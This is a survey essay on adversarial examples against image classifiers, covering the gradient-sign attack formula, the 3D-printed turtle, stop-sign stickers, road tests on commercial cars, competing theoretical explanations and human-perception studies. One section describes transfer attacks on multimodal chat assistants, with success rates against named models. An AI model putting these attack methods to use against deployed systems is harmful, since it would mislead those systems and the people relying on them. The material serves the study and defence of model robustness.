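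Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), in *The Yale Review*, still uses examples similar to the earlier ones. One is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of them were rather small, which doesn't change the answer, 190. She reports that in 2025 researchers at Apple found all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions, much as the reading programs of 2017 had when a sentence about Jeff Dean was added. Another example is a classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Mitchell presents the ruler as a case of getting the right answer for the wrong reason, and treats sensitivity to small variations as a separate worry. Her conclusion has shifted. She still doubts that the models understand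 language as people do, but she now takes their uneven record to show that their internal models of the world, if they have any, "are not like ours".

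## The panda, the turtle and the stop sign as cases of adversarial attack

The attacks that critics list derive from an experiment that Szegedy and colleagues ran in 2013 on AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition the year before. They chose a wrong label, "ostrich", and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to a photograph that would make the network give that label. They picked the photographs at random, and the network labelled every altered one an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 steps between them.

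Random noise has a much weaker effect. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, computed changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard to read, but the network's accuracy was still 51 percent.

They also found that the altered pictures transfer from one network to another. They trained two networks on separate halves of the digits. Changes computed against one network made the other misclassify digits 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to 43 percent and 2.7 percent. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture on one model and use it against another.

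Szegedy and colleagues could only guess at the cause. They suggested that the network's errors might lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere among the correct answers, as rational numbers are among the reals. A real number picked at random is practically never rational, but there is always a rational number arbitrarily close to it.

### How the gradient gives the direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space, and produced the best-known picture in the field. The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. They then changed each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The picture still looked like the same panda, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent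 confidence.

The attack reuses the calculation that trains a network. During training, a computer works out for each parameter whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. For an attack, the parameters stay fixed and the computer works out the same thing for each value in the picture, which takes about as much effort as one training step. A positive slope for a pixel's red value means that more red there would raise the loss, so the attacker adds red. Where the slope is negative, the attacker removes it. In symbols, with the loss $L$ and the limit $\varepsilon$ as before,

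$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The formula keeps only the sign of each slope because the limit applies to every value separately. Moving one value by less than $\varepsilon$ doesn't allow the attacker to move another by more, so even a value with a tiny slope should move by the full $\varepsilon$. In a network, the slopes change as the values move, so a single step only approximates the best attack. Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

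### Why many tiny changes add up

A rule much simpler than a network shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each value in a photograph by a weight, adds up the results and answers "panda" if the total is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker move each value by one brightness step, 1/255. If the attacker matches every move to the sign of its weight, all the contributions push the same way, and the score shifts by

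$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If a coin toss decides each move, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015.$$

The chosen change is 388 times as effective as the random one, though it moves no single value any further. If the photograph starts with a score of 3, the standard formula converts that to 95 percent confidence in "panda". The random change leaves the confidence at about 95 percent, while the chosen one cuts it to about 5 percent.

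This is why worst-case error differs from typical error. Someone could test the rule on a million noisy copies of the photograph and never see a mistake, because random changes to the pixels would have to produce a shift nearly 200 times the usual size. But the attacker can compute the combination of changes that produces this shift.

Real linear rules behave this way too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6 percent. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction that worked against the rule, the error rate rose to 99 percent, although people can still read such digits easily. The number of inputs and the size of the weights are enough to explain this, though a critic could correctly answer that a linear rule has no concept of a 3 either.

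Goodfellow and colleagues themselves suggested that classifiers do not learn the concepts behind their labels. They compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data but is exposed as a fake by unlikely inputs. They also thought the criticism of deep networks was "somewhat misguided", because a deep network, unlike a linear rule, can at least represent a function that resists attack. When they trained a network on attacked digits as well as ordinary ones, its error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86 and 91 percent, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

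### A turtle that survives being turned round

Early attacks were fragile. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* describes an altered picture of a cat that a classifier labelled "guacamole" when it was upright but "cat" when it was turned sideways. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) overcame this by computing a single surface pattern that works on average over many views. For a 3D-printed object, their program simulated different distances, rotations, lighting, backgrounds, camera noise and printer colour errors, and adjusted the pattern to raise the wrong label's score across all of them.

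Researchers printed a turtle with a computed pattern on its surface and took 100 photographs while walking round it. A standard ImageNet classifier with 78 percent ordinary accuracy labelled 82 of them "rifle", gave another wrong label to 16 and got 2 right. Of 100 photographs of a baseball with its own computed pattern, the classifier labelled 59 "espresso", gave another wrong label to 31 and got 10 right. It labelled the same objects correctly every time when they didn't have the patterns. In simulation, the researchers made 200 patterns for ten objects, and on average a pattern produced the label they had chosen in 83.4 percent of views.

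The attackers drew the alarming label "rifle" at random from the list, and might as easily have drawn "teapot". The classifier had no special tendency to mistake turtles for weapons. The attackers also had full access to the classifier, which let them compute its gradient, and they tested the objects on that same classifier. The experiment showed that an attack can survive changes of viewpoint and lighting, but it did not test whether the turtle would fool a system whose workings the attacker doesn't know.

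### What the stop-sign experiment tested

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used black and white stickers that a passer-by might take for graffiti. They built two road-sign classifiers themselves. The one used for the main result distinguished 17 American signs with 91 percent accuracy. In the stationary test, they photographed the stickered stop sign from fifteen positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. Its confidence was sometimes low. From one position, it assigned 0.37 to "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 to "Stop". Another design, with stickers that spelled out LOVE and HATE, worked from ten of the fifteen positions.

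For the road test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and filmed the altered sign while driving towards it from about 250 feet away, at no more than 20 miles per hour. Afterwards they took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on it. It labelled 84.8 percent of these frames "Speed Limit 45", and identified every frame of an unaltered sign correctly. The classifier did not control the car, and the researchers did not test a self-driving system.

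The cropping matters because a car's software has to find the sign before it can read it. A program that finds and labels objects is called a detector. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors on the pictures and videos from an early version of the stop-sign study, and both found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. They suspected that the computed pattern is disrupted because the boxes a detector draws around objects are imprecise, so the pattern never sits in quite the same place within the box. They did not claim that detectors were immune, and Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved attack that worked on one of the two.

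Commercial cars proved harder to attack than the research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks meant to stop a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They used four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. However, the attacks worked every time against certain functions.

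Wang and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the system keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. With a success rate of 84.8 percent per frame, an attacker would win a vote over ten independent frames about 99 percent of the time, but would succeed in all ten only about 19 percent of the time. (Real frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrations.) The cars' protection comes from a memory rule that has nothing to do with understanding signs. The same rule makes it easier to get the car to register a sign that isn't there, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

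### Explanations that do not mention concepts

Marcus told Scientific American that such attacks work because "the machine doesn't understand the scene as a whole". Researchers have proposed several causes that make no reference to understanding. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that the linear example also explains attacks on neural networks. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, so a network's score changes almost linearly with the picture, and many tiny changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the score. This also helps to explain transfer, because networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights.

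In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that adding pixels increases not only the attacker's push but also the score it has to overcome, and the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave the attacker more than fifty times as many values to change. The attacker still had to change each pixel by about 0.16 to make a linear rule get 99 percent of the digits wrong.

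Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear rule has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained rule ignores the noise, so the only way to change its answer is to turn the right half from black to white, and then the new answer is correct. Near-linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. On their account, the boundary between the two classes also has to lie at a slant, close to the data, which can happen when a rule relies on directions in which the images hardly vary.

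One geometric explanation attributes adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in the input. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. But when they searched the inner sphere for errors, they found them at an average distance of only 0.18 from a typical point, whereas the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

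They proved that on this task any model with a small error rate must have errors close to most points. If $p$ is its accuracy on the inner sphere and $n$ the number of dimensions, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error obeys

$$d \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution and $O$ hides a constant factor. To keep errors as far as possible from everything else, one would gather them in a cap around a pole. On a globe, a cap with 1 percent of the surface starts 98 percent of the way up from the equator's plane to the pole. In 500 dimensions nearly all the surface lies near the equator, so a cap with 1 percent of it starts only about 10 percent of the way up. Most points are then a short step from the cap. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result, that in high dimensions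 nearly every point of a class lies close to the class's boundary if the class takes up enough space.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, though, and the main objection is that real networks do worse than geometry requires. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of an actual network with a 0.7 percent error rate lay at an average distance of only 1.3. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the geometric limit from real image collections and concluded that geometry was "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability.

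The remaining explanation is a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial task with two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. One example can be enough to learn a rule with at most 1 percent error. Any learning method needs roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples to resist an attacker who can move every coordinate by a fixed amount. They saw a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An adversarially trained network withstood nearly all attacks on its training pictures but only 47 percent of those on test pictures, then the best published result. Its accuracy on unaltered test pictures was about 87 percent.

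The same paper contains the best objection. In a second artificial task, every coordinate is either 1 or −1, and ordinary learning is as easy as before. Linear rules again need far more data to resist attacks, but a rule that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 needs no extra data, because the rounding removes the attacker's changes. The amount of extra data needed for robustness therefore depends on the kind of data and the kind of rule, so we can't infer it for photographs from a theorem about clouds of points.

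These explanations can be combined, and Gilmer and colleagues' spheres show how. They also tried a simpler network, for which they could check every coefficient. With unlimited training points it found a perfect rule. With a million points, most of its coefficients were wrong, but the mistakes cancelled so well that its estimated error rate was practically zero. In another run they started it from a perfect rule, and further training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose sharply. Gilmer and colleagues describe such a network as "misunderstanding" the task, and on this task the word has a clear meaning, since the correct rule is known. Here, critics could fairly say that the attack exposed a wrong rule. But the repair was more data, with no change to the kind of network. (Later researchers added another explanation, that attacks often alter patterns that really do predict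 the label.)

### Robust accuracy since 2018

Many early defences against these attacks didn't work. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that they often hid or distorted the gradient, so attacks missed errors that were still there. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks published in 2020, to measure robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

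On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 47 percent in 2018 to about 74 percent in 2024. The newer figure comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which measured how robustness grows with model size and the amount of training data. The trend is slow and levels off at about 90 percent, partly because some altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object.

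Classifiers are harder to defend on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes results for several classifiers built to resist attacks, though not for all the leading ones. When attacks were limited to changes of four brightness steps out of 255, eleven of these classifiers had a robust accuracy between 38.8 and 53.6 percent, compared with an ordinary accuracy between about 70 and 79 percent.

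Larger models are more robust, but the training method matters more. Three of the classifiers, from one family, have 26, 46 and 104 million parameters and robust accuracies of 43.1, 47.0 and 49.6 percent. Two others share a design and have 88 million parameters each, but they came from different research groups and score 38.8 and 53.1 percent. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models in each category were still 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than a typical ordinary model.

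### Altered images and multimodal assistants

Chat assistants that accept pictures are far more capable than the classifiers of 2014, but attacks still mislead them. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, used through their ordinary web pages, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Attackers cannot access the gradients of such commercial models, so they rely on transfer, computing the change on openly available models and hoping it carries over.

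Researchers usually measure success by choosing a second picture as the target and checking how closely the assistant's description of the altered picture matches the target. By this measure, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2 percent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7 percent on five newer models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. The best earlier attack averaged about 45 percent on the same five. A low success rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried a better attack.

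The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for a strict threshold, a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Its best attack reached that score on Claude Opus 4.6 only 12.1 percent of the time, although the average similarity was 0.61. The attack often made the model's description more like the target, but the description still partly reflected the original picture.

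Giving a model more time to reason can help it resist adversarial attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave OpenAI's early reasoning models more computing time before they answered. In many tests the success rate of attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The models had not been trained against these attacks. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models less robust when the intermediate steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model already resists attacks fairly well, for example after adversarial training, and that model size does not explain the difference.

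Reasoning has given models little or no extra protection against altered pictures. Under the strict threshold, the best attack succeeded 3.8 percent of the time on the standard version of GPT-5.4 and 3.3 percent on the version that reasons before answering. With reasoning, the rate rose from 4.0 to 4.6 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and from 12.1 to 15.0 percent on Claude Opus 4.6. A likely reason is that the reasoning starts from the model's internal encoding of the picture, which the attack has already changed.

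## Whether adversarial changes carry real information, and whether people can read them

Near-linear networks, high dimensions and scarce data can each explain adversarial examples without assuming that the computed changes carry real information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes often do carry it. On their account, ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the label. Networks learn these patterns because they help with classification, and an attack replaces the patterns of one class with those of another.

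### A network trained on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained on correctly labelled pictures. For each training picture, they chose a new label, used the gradient to alter the picture slightly until the network gave that label, and saved the altered picture with that label. To a person, the collection looks completely mislabelled, with obvious cats labelled "deer" and ships labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

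They made two versions, one with new labels drawn at random and one in which the new label depended on the old one, so that, for example, every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes of animal. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test pictures that each network labelled correctly.

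| What the network learned from | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and about 11 percent on Restricted ImageNet. The fixed version has the lower scores but is the better evidence. In that version, the visible animal predicts the new label perfectly, so a network that relied on it would call cat-like things "deer" and get the ordinary test pictures wrong. To call a real deer "deer", the network must have learned something from the altered cats that real deer also have, and only the attack could have put it there.

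Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, written $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has done the worst within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

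A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it at will. Suppose that a feature $f$ averages 0.5 on cows and −0.5 on camels, and that an invisible change to a picture can move it by 2. An attacker can then make $f$ negative for a typical cow. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for helping with unaltered pictures, so it does not favor ears or a tail over a pattern of this kind.

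This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures will tend to find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version. The designs that learned more from it were also misled more often by the first network's adversarial examples.

The experiment is a problem for Bengio's diagnosis that networks cannot tell what matters from incidental details, because those details predict the label, and predicting the label was the networks' only task. A critic can still say that a pattern a tiny change can reverse is not what makes an animal a deer, and that seems right given what the word means. But then the network's fault is that it relies on evidence people cannot see and would not count, rather than responding to meaningless patterns.

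### Leaks, mistakes and bugs

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments, with replies, in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but rebuilt the relabelling experiment independently and got it to work.

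Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, nevertheless found a leak in the version with random labels. An attack that pushes a cat towards "deer" may also very slightly strengthen patterns that are hard to reverse, and a network can learn from these if they are consistent, even when they are too faint for people to notice. Goh trained a linear rule restricted to patterns that provably survive small changes. After training on the random version, it got 23.5 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures right, so fragile patterns don't fully explain the random version's result. After training on the fixed version, it got 6.8 percent right, which is worse than guessing, so the leak doesn't explain the fixed version's result.

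Another comment showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any attack. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures right. He had it label the training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures, with their wrong labels, got 49.7 percent of the test pictures right. Wallace argues that a trained network's mistakes still carry much of what it has learned. He also taught a network to read handwritten digits with 91 percent accuracy using only pictures of clothes, which another network had labelled as digits.

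In their reply to the comments, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued that Wallace was describing their own hypothesis. A half-trained network may call a horse on a green field "frog" because green backgrounds are in fact associated with frogs, and a new network can learn this association from the mistake.

A counterexample from the same discussion also challenges Wallace's explanation. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to mislead one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starts, still gave the right answer. It misled its target 98.6 percent of the time, about as often as a standard attack. But it made a newly trained network give the intended wrong label only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling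 experiment with these pictures, the new network got only 2.5 percent of ordinary test pictures right. It had learned to go by the visible object, and it gave the shifted label 75.9 percent of the time. The wrong labels in this experiment also came from a trained network, but the new network learned almost nothing true from them.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to find. Every picture was all black or all white, with some noise in the pixels, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can solve this task even after very large changes to the pictures. But when a network was trained on 10,000 examples until it matched 99.9 percent of the labels, wrong ones included, changes of 0.01 on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white flipped its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data resisted attack, so the weakness came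 from fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. Their point was that removing bugs will not remove the examples that do. (The title of the original paper may have given a different impression.)

The strength of the effect also varies. With a standard attack and fixed labels, Nakkiran's fresh network got 23.7 percent of the test pictures right and gave the shifted label on 40.4 percent, so it relied on the visible object more often than on the fragile pattern. When he limited the overall length of the change instead of the largest change to any value, the network got 33.2 percent right and gave the shifted label on 27.3 percent.

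### How far the result generalises

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 percent with random labels and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. They then measured how often ordinary attacks produce Nakkiran's kind of example. For each successful attack on one network, they checked whether the altered picture also changed the output of four others that differed only in their random start. They counted the example as an "adversarial bug" if it hardly changed those outputs.

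With changes of one brightness step out of 255, 51 percent of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the other networks. With changes of eight steps, only 0.1 percent had so little effect. Very small changes therefore often exploit a quirk of one network, while larger changes mostly alter patterns that all the networks use.

The two kinds also respond to different training methods. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that still work well after small adjustments. It cut the share of bugs at one brightness step from 51 to 9 percent, but attackers could still reverse the useful patterns with changes as small as before. After adversarial training, attackers needed changes about four times as large. The term "adversarial example" therefore covers at least two weaknesses, even though it is the most precisely defined of the four failures.

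It is more doubtful that the fragile patterns are useful beyond ordinary classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust patterns and another that contained mainly fragile ones. They trained networks on each version with labels, and also by three methods that use no labels: matching different views of a picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. A simple rule then turned what each network had learned into labels. With every method, the robust patterns gave at least 79 percent of the accuracy that the original pictures gave. The fragile patterns gave only 31 percent with the worst method.

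Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their standard is demanding, because a pattern can predict a label even if only some training methods find it. The fragile patterns also came from a network trained with labels, which gave that method an advantage. But patterns extracted from the other three kinds of network did not carry over either. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design, though they transferred well between different designs trained with labels.

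Another of the original experiments has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a training set of mainly robust patterns, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their classifier was 42.2 percent accurate under attacks of three brightness steps, compared with 3.7 percent for an ordinary one. Under attacks of eight steps, it was only 2.0 percent accurate, compared with 61.6 percent for the adversarially trained network. They found that their classifier had gone back to using fragile patterns, apparently because robust patterns can be made up of fragile ones.

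Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap slightly. An attacker can activate many features a little, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the one that matters. In small artificial networks, with 100 features and 20 internal units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, which they measured indirectly.

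One explanation for the relabelling result is that attacks activate combinations of circuits that are useful on ordinary pictures. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On artificial data where the non-robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those.

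### Noise, pattern or artefact

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that a fragile pattern might be an artefact, rather than noise or a real regularity in the data, the two options that much of this debate assumes. An artefact is a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world, such as a lens flare or the Doppler effect. When a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the drop to work out the train's speed.

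An artefact can therefore be both predictive and misleading, and its value depends on what it is used for. Buckner's most detailed example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps, the sum overshoots near the jump. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help show when each beat occurs, but it would give the wrong voltage, which could lead to serious mistakes in setting a pacemaker.

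Buckner did not think scientists should discard patterns merely because people cannot perceive them. Some animals have four types of colour receptor and see real differences in plumage that most people miss. He drew on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who suggested that people find certain features natural because noticing them helped their ancestors survive, but who expected sciences to outgrow this sense of what is natural as they matured. Buckner speculated that networks which predict how proteins fold might already be using patterns that people cannot grasp.

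He recommended classifying the patterns, finding out which designs and settings produce each kind, and checking whether the same pattern appears under very different methods, which would make it less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Li and colleagues' experiment can serve as such a check, and the fragile patterns did badly on it. That makes them look more like artefacts than features of the things pictured, though they would still help a classifier that only has to label more pictures from the same source.

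### Stripes that a network calls a school bus

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced "fooling images", which, unlike the panda and the stop sign, show nothing in particular but still receive a confident label from a network. Their program varied patterns at random, kept the ones that raised the network's score for some label, and repeated this over many generations. Varying each pixel separately produced images that looked like television static, while varying formulas that draw a whole picture produced regular shapes and colours, such as the stripes that the network labelled "school bus".

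These pictures are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, since they have no original image and no correct label. ImageNet's list has no entry for "a pattern of stripes", so "school bus" may be one of the better answers available. The confidence, which was often above 99 percent, still needs explaining.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the more regular fooling images to 200 people. Each image came with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from the other images, and people had to guess which was the network's. They were right 74 percent of the time. In another experiment, people chose from all 48 labels. A variant of that experiment kept the 48 labels but asked only "What is this?", without mentioning a machine.

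Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance, and the figures were close to 90 percent. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this is a poor measure of how much people and networks agree. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing blindly matches the network once on average, so two matches counted as better than chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, 45 percent of people guessing blindly would have counted as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the network gave the same answer.

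| Pictures and task | People above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| The same, network's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| The same, guess the network's label from 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| The same, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Static-like images, match a label to one of eight | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
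| Altered digits, guess the network's wrong answer | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |

Both sets of figures are correct. Agreement of 10 percent is nearly five times what guessing would give, so the pictures contain something that people can use. But none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the pictures. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. A few pictures, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", looked like what their labels named.

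Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and rough shape. For example, the network labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is an easy choice if the other options are a bagel and a robin. To test this, they showed people ten of the pictures with four possible labels for each. One group saw the network's label with three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time. Another group saw it with three labels that fit the same obvious features, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the volcano. This group agreed with the network 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

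Zhou and Firestone had suggested that the network's high confidence may partly result from the formula that turns scores into percentages, which exaggerates a lead. A similar formula applied to a crowd's votes might make the crowd look just as certain. That is a fair point about the percentages, but it requires the crowd to have a clear favourite. When people chose among similar labels, they had almost no favourite, whereas the network had preferred "volcano" to all 999 alternatives, including "lighter" and "missile".

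In further experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks depended heavily on the choice of pictures. The researchers could easily generate fooling images on which people did no better than chance. Even pictures that several networks labelled the same way produced low and variable agreement.

### Small changes and brief glimpses

Zhou and Firestone's pictures all had changes that people could see, so we can learn little about the panda from these experiments. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested a case closer to the panda, but its changes, of 32 brightness steps out of 255, were still noticeable on the screen. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues computed each change against ten networks at once to make it more likely to transfer. They also gave each network a first layer that blurred the edges of the picture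 as the eye does.

Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". A control condition used the same adversarial change flipped upside down, to check whether any extra mistakes came only from lower picture quality. In another condition, neither label was right, so people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. This tested whether the change could influence which label people chose as well as cause errors.

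Elsayed and colleagues found that the computed changes influenced the choices of people who saw the images only briefly. The short exposure left the brain little time for feedback and second looks, neither of which the networks had. The researchers had kept the changes small enough that people with unlimited time would still see the original animal.

In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported that adversarial changes influenced people even without such brief exposures. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, for instance, a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance. Because they were comparing two versions, a very weak impression can affect their answer without changing what they think the picture shows.

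More recent work has used networks to find pictures that people find ambiguous. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures near the point where a network switches from one label to another, and used people's answers to adjust the network to particular individuals. The researchers then made pictures meant to steer a person towards one of two labels. With animal pictures, this worked best for pairs such as crab and insect or frog and turtle. These ambiguous pictures are quite different from an altered picture of a panda that everyone still sees as a panda.

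### Would a person make these mistakes?

Marcus remarked that no healthy person would mistake a turtle for a rifle. If he meant what people would call the object, none of these experiments contradicts him, because in every one people chose from options that the researchers supplied. Even when asked "What is this?", people had to pick from a list of 48 labels and could not answer "coloured stripes" or "nothing".

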